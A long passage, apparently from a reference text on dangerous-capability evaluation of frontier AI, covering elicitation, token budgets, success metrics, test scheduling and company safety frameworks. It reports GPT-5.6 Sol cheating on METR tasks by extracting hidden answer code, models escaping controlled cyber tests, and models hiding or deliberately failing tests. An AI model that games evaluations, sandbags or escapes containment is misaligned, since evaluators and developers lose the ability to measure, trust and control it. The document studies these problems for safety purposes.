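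Evaluators also record the settings they tried and discarded, so that others can judge whether the final configuration was fair.

If evaluators fit the method too closely to the tuning tasks, the score on those tasks overstates what the model can do elsewhere. The score on unseen tasks may be too low, because narrow tuning can make the model worse at them. METR's guidelines treat a much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the unseen ones as a warning sign, and suggest also testing a version with less tuning to see whether it does better on the unseen tasks.

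The split leaves fewer tasks for the final test. If a model tries each of a suite's 70 tasks once and fails them all, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 4%. If evaluators keep only 14 tasks for the final test, the bound after 14 failures is 19%. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more, so a suite with thousands of tasks doesn't need to use three quarters of them for tuning.

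Some failures will remain in the final test, and METR's guidelines sort them by how easily they could be fixed. A failure is spurious if a small, general fix would remove it, as when the agent software cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. Evaluators fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Evaluators try to fix real failures on the tuning tasks but not in the final test. Trade-offs fall in between, because a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. For example, making the model check every step may make it so careful that it runs out of tokens. Evaluators may fix these failures or treat them as real, provided they first made a reasonable attempt to fix them on the tuning tasks.

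These rules lean towards avoiding missed capabilities. Counting an interrupted run as a success assumes that the model would have finished, and METR says that evaluators must not use their discretion over reruns to lower the score. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR would like a second team to test this by trying to improve it. It also suggests applying the whole procedure to a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, to see whether the elicitation recovers that ability. METR had not yet run a full evaluation under these rules and described them as reasoned guesses.

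### Token budgets

Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed the result of a cyber test, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and Irregular, reports that recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so further gains get more expensive. A 50-million-token run still cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

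McFadyen and colleagues found that the gain varies greatly from one kind of task to another. They gave six models larger budgets on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
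| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The medical result is more striking, because a budget over 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an attack. If so, evaluators who find that large budgets matter in cyber tests can't assume the same for written biology questions. McFadyen and colleagues add that flat results may reflect their fairly simple methods, and that other tools might achieve more with the same tokens.

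A low token budget also runs out first on the longest tasks, which are often the worrying ones. AISI found that the computing a model needs for a task grows roughly in step with the time a skilled person would take, from millions of tokens for an hour-long task to billions for a week-long one. For the best recent models, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of the cyber tasks they can complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14. An evaluation with an eight-hour threshold would therefore flag these models only on the larger budget.

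One way to choose a budget is to keep raising it until the model stops solving harder tasks, which AISI is trying to turn into a rule for a "minimum informative budget". A second way is to find the budget at which each success costs least. Smaller budgets produce hardly any successes, and larger ones waste money on runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. A thrifty attacker would choose the cheapest point, but a wealthy one might spend far more. To rule a capability out, evaluators therefore need the first method. METR's 2024 rule of allowing twice the human cost meets that standard only if performance has levelled off by then.

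A small token budget is still useful for measuring how fast cyber ability is growing. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. The resulting figures show a trend and shouldn't be read as the most the models can do.

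### Three measures of success

Evaluators have to summarize the completed runs as a number. The simplest is the average success rate, *p* = *s*/*n*, where *s* is the number of successes in *n* runs.

Another measure of success is the chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts, called pass@k. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With several tasks, evaluators should calculate it for each task and then average the results. Suppose a model never succeeds at half the tasks and succeeds 40% of the time at the others. Its average success rate is 20%, and putting that into the formula gives an 89% chance of success within ten attempts. The correct average is about 50%, because the model almost always succeeds at the second half within ten attempts but never at the first.

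Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a third measure, the expected cost per success. This is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes, or *c*/*p* if an average run costs *c* and the success rate is *p*. A model that succeeds in 2% of runs at $5 a run costs $250 per success.

The measures can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a developer would raise the alarm at an average success rate of 10%, a 50% chance of success within ten attempts, or a cost per success of $1,000 or less. Model A is the one just described, and model B succeeds in 30% of runs at $400 per run.

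| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 2%: pass | 30%: alarm |
| At least one success in 10 attempts | 18%: pass | 97%: alarm |
| Expected cost per success | $250: alarm | $1,333: pass |

The second row depends heavily on *k*. With 100 attempts, model A would succeed at least once 87% of the time, and it would set off the alarm too.

Average success is a suitable measure for threats that need reliability, such as the autonomous systems in METR's example protocol, and for attackers who get only one chance. Irregular describes a state group attacking a particular live system, where a failed attempt alerts the defenders and may permanently close the way in. Such a group needs a high chance of success in very few attempts, so model A is not much use to it at $5 or any other price.

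Pass@k suits an attacker who can make a limited number of attempts and needs one to work, with *k* set to that number. The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked. McFadyen and colleagues normally gave a model credit if any of its answers was right, even when it had received no feedback. When they scored only its first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest in medicine, where models often reached a good answer and then moved on to a worse one. (In a small pilot, another model could often pick out the good answer, so this protection may not last.)

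Cost per success is a suitable measure when evaluating the risk of broad cybercrime. Criminals of this kind can attack many targets, rarely face consequences for failing, and need to succeed only occasionally, so money is their main constraint. Irregular gives two examples from its own tests that a reader might have dismissed on success rate alone. A leading model exploited a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. It completed a task involving lateral movement and a recently published vulnerability in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success.

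These costs are less exact than they look. A success rate of 4.16% could come from one success in 24 runs. The 95% interval would then range from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from about $190 to $38,000. The cost per success also depends on when evaluators stop a failing run. Successful runs at the second task cost only $7.15 on average, so most of the money went on failed runs. If every successful run cost $15 or less, an attacker who stopped each run at $15 would pay at most about $360 per success.

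An attacker who spent the expected cost of $250 on model A would still fail 36% of the time, and would need to spend $745 for a 95% chance of success. Because prices fall, Irregular notes that a $500 success might cost $50 a year later, and suggests reporting token counts as well. For biological weapons, the model is probably a small part of the total cost, since each serious attempt also requires materials and laboratory time and risks discovery. Counting only tokens would therefore greatly underestimate the cost of such an attack.

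If a model never succeeds at a task, evaluators can't calculate the cost per success, but they can estimate a lower bound. By the rule of three, this is about a third of what they have spent. For example, if a model has failed a task many times at a total cost of $10,000, an attacker using the same methods would have to spend at least about $3,300 per success. If evaluators drop a task after spending a few dollars, they learn almost nothing about its cost per success.

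Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, defend the opposite approach, which is to try one long, realistic task once or a few times and have people step in when the model hits an irrelevant obstacle. Their agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with one avoidable intervention. Such tests give early warning of what is possible, and repeating them hundreds of times would be unaffordable. They concede that one success doesn't show what would happen on a typical attempt, and recommend adding pass@k or success per dollar where evaluators can afford it. A single success of this kind can justify an alarm about feasibility, but a single failure is very weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

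### The 32-step attack range

Anterola and colleagues' cyber threshold uses a simulated network attack from AISI called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

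In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, had finished the attack range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, one more than in the count Anterola and colleagues used. The newer checkpoint's improvement over the older one, from 3 to 6, could be luck. If the two were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time (calculated for this reference). But the newer checkpoint also finished AISI's other attack range in 3 of 10 attempts, and the older one had never finished it.

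The token budget mattered at least as much as the checkpoint. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, both checkpoints would have failed all ten attempts. A developer whose alarm threshold was two successes would then have passed a model that finishes the attack more often than not. In April, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so three in ten was a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint levelled off within 100 million tokens, at an average number of steps that was high but short of the full attack, so a larger budget alone would probably not have raised its score much.

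The choice of measure also matters. An attacker who can try three times would succeed at least once with probability 66% at the April rate and 94% at the May rate. The model used at most 333 million tokens per success in the April result and at most 167 million in the May result (calculated for this reference). Both measures assume that failed attempts have no other consequences for the attacker. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the measures fit attacks on small, poorly protected networks. AISI says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

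### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

With GPT-5.6 Sol, a flagship OpenAI model, the difficulty was deciding which runs were successes at all. When METR (2026) gave it software tasks in June, the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

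| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. That rule tends to cause misses, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success tends to cause false alarms. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so that choice isn't neutral either. Each of these runs would have ended in either success or failure if the model had followed the rules, so its honest horizon probably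 lies between the estimate that counts cheating as failure and the one that counts it as success. That range includes values on both sides of 40 hours, so a developer with a cut-off there could not use it to decide.

How to score a run in which the model cheats depends on the threat. If the worry is that a model could do AI research without people, a run with a stolen answer should not count as a success, because the model didn't do the research. If the worry is cyberattacks, finding and exploiting an unintended weakness is close to the skill being tested, so evaluators should at least record it as evidence. Where possible, evaluators should close the loophole and run the task again, as METR's 2024 guidelines recommend for faulty tasks. The international network also advises cutting internet access where it isn't essential and using other models to scan the records for cheating. Clearer instructions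 may help too, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. Based on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise rates the model below High for AI self-improvement, though High for cybersecurity and biology. METR's conclusion is plausible, but the trend is weak support for it, because an evaluation is supposed to detect a model that breaks from the trend and this one could not have.

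### Stronger elicitation needs stronger containment

A model that cheats on a test spoils the measurement, and if it leaves the test environment to do so, it can also harm other people. Developers halted some of their testing after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and CSIS notes that more frontier models have since been found to have escaped controlled cyber tests. The drawbacks of a protocol therefore include the harm that the test itself might do.

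That harm is likely to grow with stronger elicitation. To reduce misses, evaluators switch off refusals, add tools and let the model work for tens of millions of tokens, and each of these also makes an escape more likely or more damaging. Each extra run also adds another chance of an escape. In the earlier example with a loss ratio of 5, a developer could justify paying up to about $7,500 for each additional run. If every run also had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 million of damage to somebody else, the expected harm would be $10,000 a run, and the extra runs would not be worthwhile. Better isolation that cut the chance to 1 in 100,000 would reduce the expected harm to $100 a run.

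Evaluators can limit the exposure by starting with modest elicitation. If the model already exceeds the cut-off, they need not push harder. They should move to larger budgets and more powerful tools only after a negative result, and the protocol should require the stronger containment to be in place before that stage. The protocol should also state beforehand that an escape stops the test and counts as a positive result for cyber capability, so that nobody can later dismiss it as a technical fault.

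Small developers and outside evaluators may not be able to provide containment of this standard. CSIS wants the US Congress to fund secure cyber ranges and controlled biological facilities, which would let more people run demanding tests safely. Until small developers and outside evaluators have access to such facilities, they can use weaker elicitation and a lower cut-off. In the invented example, elicitation that halves both success rates misses 65% of dangerous models when the cut-off is four successes. Lowering the cut-off to two reduces the misses to 18% but flags 17% of acceptable models. The test that matches the attackers misses 12% of dangerous models and flags 6% of acceptable ones.

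## Dividing a limited budget across tests and over time

Weaker elicitation with a lower cut-off saves money on one test. A developer also has to divide its budget among many tests, from easy ones that current models nearly pass to hard ones that only a very dangerous model could pass, and decide how often to run them. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat this problem mathematically. (Figures for invented examples in this section are calculations for this reference.)

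### One scale of danger

Bova and colleagues place every dangerous capability on a single scale, *y*, from mild to severe. Each AI model has a true level on this scale, which nobody can observe directly. Evaluators run tests at many levels, and their estimate is the highest level at which the model passes a test. Bova and colleagues assume that a model never passes a test above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

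The quality of the tests at each level is the test sensitivity, *r*(*y*). In a narrow band of levels of width d*y*, the tests detect the model's ability with a probability of about *r*(*y*) × d*y*. For the estimate to be no higher than *y*, the model must escape detection in every band between *y* and its true level. Multiplying the chances of escape gives, as the bands become narrower,

*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*),

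where the integral runs from *y* to the true level. If *y* is the capability threshold, *F*(*y*) is the probability of a miss, and 1 − *F*(*y*) is the chance of detecting that the model has crossed the threshold.

Suppose the sensitivity is 2 at every level. Evaluators then catch a model 0.2 units past the threshold with probability 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%, and a model 1 unit past it with probability 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. Doubling the sensitivity to 4 would raise these figures to 55% and 98%, so small crossings are hard to catch even with good tests.

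If the only aim is to detect a crossing, the best place for tests is just above the threshold, because tests there apply to every model that has crossed it, while tests further up apply only to models far beyond it. Spreading the same total sensitivity over five units above the threshold instead of one would cut the chance of catching a model one unit past the threshold from 86% to 33%.

### Tests near the frontier and tests near the threshold

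Bova and colleagues tried several arrangements of tests on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and models rising by one unit per time step. Their results imply sensitivities of 2 for good tests, 0.5 for mediocre ones and 0.1 where testing is thin. The table recalculates the outcomes from those values:

| Where the tests are concentrated | Sensitivity there | Crossings never detected | Average delay if detected |
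|---|---|---|---|
| All levels | 2 | under 0.01% | 0.5 steps |
| All levels | 0.5 | 8% | 1.6 steps |
| Below level 6 | 2 | 9% | 0.5 steps |
| Below level 6 | 0.5 | 41% | 1.3 steps |
| Above level 6 | 2 | under 0.1% | 1.4 steps |
| Above level 6 | 0.5 | 12% | 2.2 steps |

The delays count only crossings that evaluators eventually detect, so mediocre tests below level 6 seem faster than mediocre tests at all levels, although they miss five times as many crossings.

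Concentrating good tests above level 6 eventually catches nearly every threshold crossing, but it gives evaluators no advance warning. When a model reaches the threshold at level 5, they estimate its level at only about 1.1 on average, compared with 4.5 if there were good tests at all levels.

In another simulation, a developer funds tests generously at first, then cuts back because competitors are releasing models quickly. Its estimates improve for a while, but then the models outgrow the early tests, and just past the threshold the estimates become far too low. Bova and colleagues consider this pattern especially dangerous because the early success could persuade people that they understand the risks well.

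One recommendation is that developers split a fixed budget between tests near the level of current models and tests for more severe dangers. Suppose a developer's best model is at level 3 and the threshold is at level 5. The developer can afford a total sensitivity of 4, either 2 over each of two units or 4 over one unit, and has no tests elsewhere.

| How the developer spends its budget | Average underestimate of today's model | Chance of catching a later model at level 6 |
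|---|---|---|
| All on levels 1 to 3 | 0.5 units | 0% |
| Half on levels 1 to 3, half on levels 5 to 6 | 1.0 unit | 86% |
| All on levels 5 to 6 | 3.0 units | 98% |

Moving the second half of the budget to tests at the threshold adds only 12 percentage points to the chance of detection, and the developer can no longer measure its models' current capabilities.

If developers spend everything near the frontier, their errors can also accumulate, because they place new tests where they expect the next model to be. If their past estimates were too low, the new tests will be too low as well. A developer that spends everything at the threshold may see no upward trend and become complacent, cutting its testing or speeding up its research. It may also overlook harm below the threshold if it set the threshold too high. Bova and colleagues suggest that, while progress is slow and the threshold is still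 distant, developers add new tests near the threshold and record beforehand what results to expect if their current estimates are right and if they are too low.

This advice is sensible, but a developer can't use the formula to decide how large the budget should be. Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and concluded that converting the published pass rates into sensitivities was too difficult for now.

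The single scale is another weakness. A model may be excellent at hacking and poor at biology, so a test of one is weak evidence of its danger in the other. Some abilities are also more dangerous together than any one is alone. OpenAI has since considered something close to a single scale for general ability. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report, the company sees perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ for models, and would combine it with other tests. Such a scale could help a developer decide when to test again, but it could not show whether the model can make a weapon.

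The assumption that tests never raise false alarms matters more for budgeting. Because the estimate is the highest level passed, one accidental pass can make it too high. If a model takes 20 tests above its true level and has a 2% chance of passing each one by accident, for instance because the answer leaked, the estimate will be too high 33% of the time. Extra tests can only help in the formula because it leaves out this risk, which grows with the number of tests.

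### A cheap screen before a costly test

Developers can reduce false alarms by retesting flagged models with a test that is less likely to flag acceptable ones. Suppose a cheap screen, such as an automated question set, catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of acceptable ones. A costly test, such as an uplift trial, catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%. If the errors are independent and an alarm requires both tests to be positive, the combination catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% of acceptable ones.

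At a 10% prior, the screen sends 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 36.5% of models on to the costly test. If that test costs $1.9 million, as the 2025 laboratory trial did, and the screen costs $100,000, the average cost per model is about $0.8 million, compared with $1.9 million if every model went straight to the costly test.

Staging gives a dangerous model two chances to go undetected. A developer could instead raise the alarm when either test is positive, and give the costly test only to models that pass the screen. The table compares these rules. Expected loss is again in units of one false alarm, with *L* as the loss ratio, and excludes the cost of testing.

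| Rule for the alarm | Dangerous models caught | Acceptable models flagged | Models needing the costly test | Expected loss, *L* = 5 | Expected loss, *L* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen positive | 95% | 30% | 0% | 0.295 | 0.520 |
| Costly test positive | 90% | 5% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.545 |
| Both positive | 85.5% | 1.5% | 36.5% | **0.086** | 0.739 |
| Either positive | 99.5% | 33.5% | 63.5% | 0.304 | **0.327** |

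Requiring both tests to be positive is the best of the four rules when a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, but the worst when a miss is fifty times as bad, worse even than using the cheap screen alone.

A developer can respond differently to the two stages. In the earlier example with filters and pauses, a miss is a loss of 50 units, unneeded filters are a loss of 1, and an unneeded pause is a loss of 10. Filters prevent 80% of the harm. They are worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 2.4%, and a pause is worthwhile if it is above 47%.

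| Results so far | Chance that the model is dangerous | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Screen negative | 0.8% | No filters |
| Screen positive | 26% | Filters |
| Screen positive, costly test negative | 3.6% | Keep the filters |
| Both positive | 86% | Pause |

The costly test can justify a pause here, but it would have to catch at least 93% of dangerous models to justify removing the filters, and it doesn't. A developer that hopes to lift a precaution later should check beforehand whether its follow-up test is good enough.

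OpenAI followed a similar sequence with GPT-6 Astra, taking precautions first and rating the model Critical only after further tests.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

If the two tests' errors are correlated, for example because both reward models for remembering published answers, a second stage may add much less than these figures suggest. In the worst case, the screen also flags every acceptable model that the costly test wrongly flags. Requiring two positives then flags 5% of acceptable models instead of 1.5%, the same as using the costly test alone. The developer still saves money, because only the same 36.5% of models go on to the costly test.

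Shared misses mainly reduce detection when a positive result on either test is enough to raise the alarm. If the costly test misses every dangerous model that the screen misses, this rule catches 95% of dangerous models, compared with 99.5% if the tests' errors are independent. Requiring both tests to be positive would catch 90%, slightly more than with independent errors.

These figures still assume that each test's catch rate is right. If developers measured the rates on positive controls that performed as well as they could, but one dangerous model in ten deliberately fails every test, requiring two positives catches only 77% of dangerous models, while the other rule catches about 90%. A third test wouldn't help if those models could recognise it too. Stages are more useful when they fail for different reasons, as a written exam and a laboratory trial probably do.

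A confirming test also lets a developer explain away a positive result on the screening test, as METR feared. Bova and colleagues think this is common close to a deadline, so the protocol should name the second test and its cut-off before anyone runs the first.

### How large a safety buffer has to be

Models improve between tests, and safeguards take time to install. The safety buffer between the cut-off and the capability threshold therefore has to be at least

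rate of progress × (time between tests + time to respond) + allowance for error.

The allowance covers measurement errors and improvements that people find after release, and it has to be larger for a model whose files are published.

Suppose the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every six months. A developer tests every six months and needs two months to install safeguards. In those eight months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(8/6), or about 2.5, so the cut-off should be 40% of the capability threshold. For a 40-hour threshold, that is 16 hours.

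A 16-hour cut-off leaves no allowance for error. For example, the upper end of METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was more than twice its central estimate. To cover an error that large, the developer would have to lower the cut-off to about 7 hours.

Faster progress shortens the permissible time between tests by more than one might expect, because the two months for installing safeguards stay the same. Applying METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up (1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8) to the example gives the following choices:

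| Pace of progress | Time between tests, keeping the cut-off at 40% | Cut-off, still testing every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 6 months | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 3.3 months | 25% |
| 1.9 times | 2.2 months | 17% |
| 2.8 times | 0.9 months | 8% |
| 4 times | none is short enough | 2.5% |

At METR's central estimate, the developer would have to test almost three times as often. If progress were four times the original pace, even continuous testing would not leave enough time to install the safeguards. At that point, building them before any alarm helps more than running another test. Anthropic did this before it had Claude Opus 4's results.

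A buffer also has a drawback. If progress continues at the expected pace, the alarm goes off eight months before a model reaches the threshold, so every model that triggers it during those months is still acceptable.

### Sudden jumps in ability

This calculation assumes fairly smooth progress. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make a similar assumption, "approximate continuity", in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect no large jumps in general ability as long as computing power and research effort increase gradually. They don't assume any limit on progress per month, because AI systems that automate research could leave developers very little time to notice a problem and react.

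It therefore makes sense to schedule tests by growth in computing and research effort as well as by the calendar. But installing safeguards still takes weeks or months, so measuring the interval between tests differently doesn't remove the effect of faster progress.

A particular danger may rise unevenly even if general ability rises smoothly. Bova and colleagues consider an S-shaped relationship, in which danger rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A buffer based on average progress would be too small for the steep part. Stelling and colleagues want safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

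The choice of score can make a jump look more sudden than it was. On AISI's 32-step network attack, a developer that counted only complete attacks would have recorded zero for every model before Claude Mythos Preview, which leaves no room for a buffer. The average number of steps completed would have given some warning, since Claude Opus 4.6 had already averaged 16.

Bova and colleagues suggest that regulators also require developers to scale up in smaller increments if earlier models proved more dangerous than people thought at release and new ones are close to the threshold. This gives evaluators more chances to test at each level, though development takes longer.

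### What company frameworks require

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the calculation above. It defines an alert threshold, which is meant to flag when a model may reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if the rate of progress suggests that the gap between the two thresholds is no longer large enough.

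Google also tests in stages. It fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. After further training, staff compare the updated version with the last fully assessed one on size, general benchmark scores and other characteristics. They may also run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. Another full assessment is necessary only if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting its risk.

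The framework gives no figure for the buffer or the time between tests. Google's first version, from May 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the second version, from February 2025, Google DeepMind said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly".

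If a model sets off the alert but Google judges that it is still far from the capability threshold and that its risks are acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the original alert threshold was too cautious. But without a published buffer, outsiders can't tell whether Google corrected a mistake or loosened its standard.

The current version of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, requires regular Risk Reports, plus a separate analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. These extra analyses help protect against large jumps in capability or risk between regular reports, but Anthropic decides what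 counts as significant. It also says that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI wants tests that it can repeat often. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run, so it is building evaluations that scale. The possibility of improvement without a major training run is a good argument against scheduling tests by computing power alone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is less definite about timing, saying that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". In August 2026 OpenAI described frontier capabilities as rapidly accelerating and promised to revise its Preparedness Framework.

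A fixed trigger such as Google's original sixfold increase in effective compute does lead to more frequent tests when effective compute grows faster. Anthropic's policy uses a ninefold increase per year as an example of normal progress, and an 81-fold increase as an example of twice that rate. With a sixfold trigger, a developer would test about every ten months at the first rate and every five months at the second. If it still tested every ten months at the doubled rate, effective compute would grow 39-fold between tests.

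### Weak tests far from the threshold

Making most tests cheap allows more frequent testing on the same budget. While models are far from a capability threshold, a full test may be needlessly expensive and produce only failures, which can't show whether one model is better than another. An easier version of the same task costs less and provides more information. As long as every model that can do the real task can also do the easier one, models will pass the easier test first, which gives evaluators an early warning.

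A cheap test is less reliable when it measures a different skill from the full test. The harder it is to predict performance on the real task from the cheap test, the lower the cheap test's cut-off has to be. Whichever skill the cheap test measures, the developer has to have the full test ready when a model reaches the cut-off, or be willing to pause until it is.

Under Bova and colleagues' formula, a less sensitive test suite needs a cut-off further below the capability threshold. To have a 95% chance of flagging a model that has just reached the threshold, a suite with a sensitivity of 2 needs a cut-off 1.5 units below it, while a suite with a sensitivity of 0.5 needs one 6 units below. The weaker suite can still clear a model 8 units below the threshold. But it would have about an 86% chance of flagging a model 2 units below, and the developer would then need the better tests to find out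 how close that model is.

Weak elicitation is harder to allow for. Better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, and a buffer wide enough to cover a gain that large would flag nearly every model. Developers should therefore use basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, tools and fine-tuning, even in cheap tests. They can leave the slower search for the best prompt until a model gets closer to the threshold.

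Developers should be much more reluctant to save on building the harder tests. Bova and colleagues point out that a developer that starts late has to spend more in less time, and knows less about the trend when it decides where to place its tests. If a new laboratory trial takes a year to prepare and the ability in question doubles every six months, work has to start by the time the best models reach a quarter of the threshold, or a sixteenth if the ability doubles every three months.
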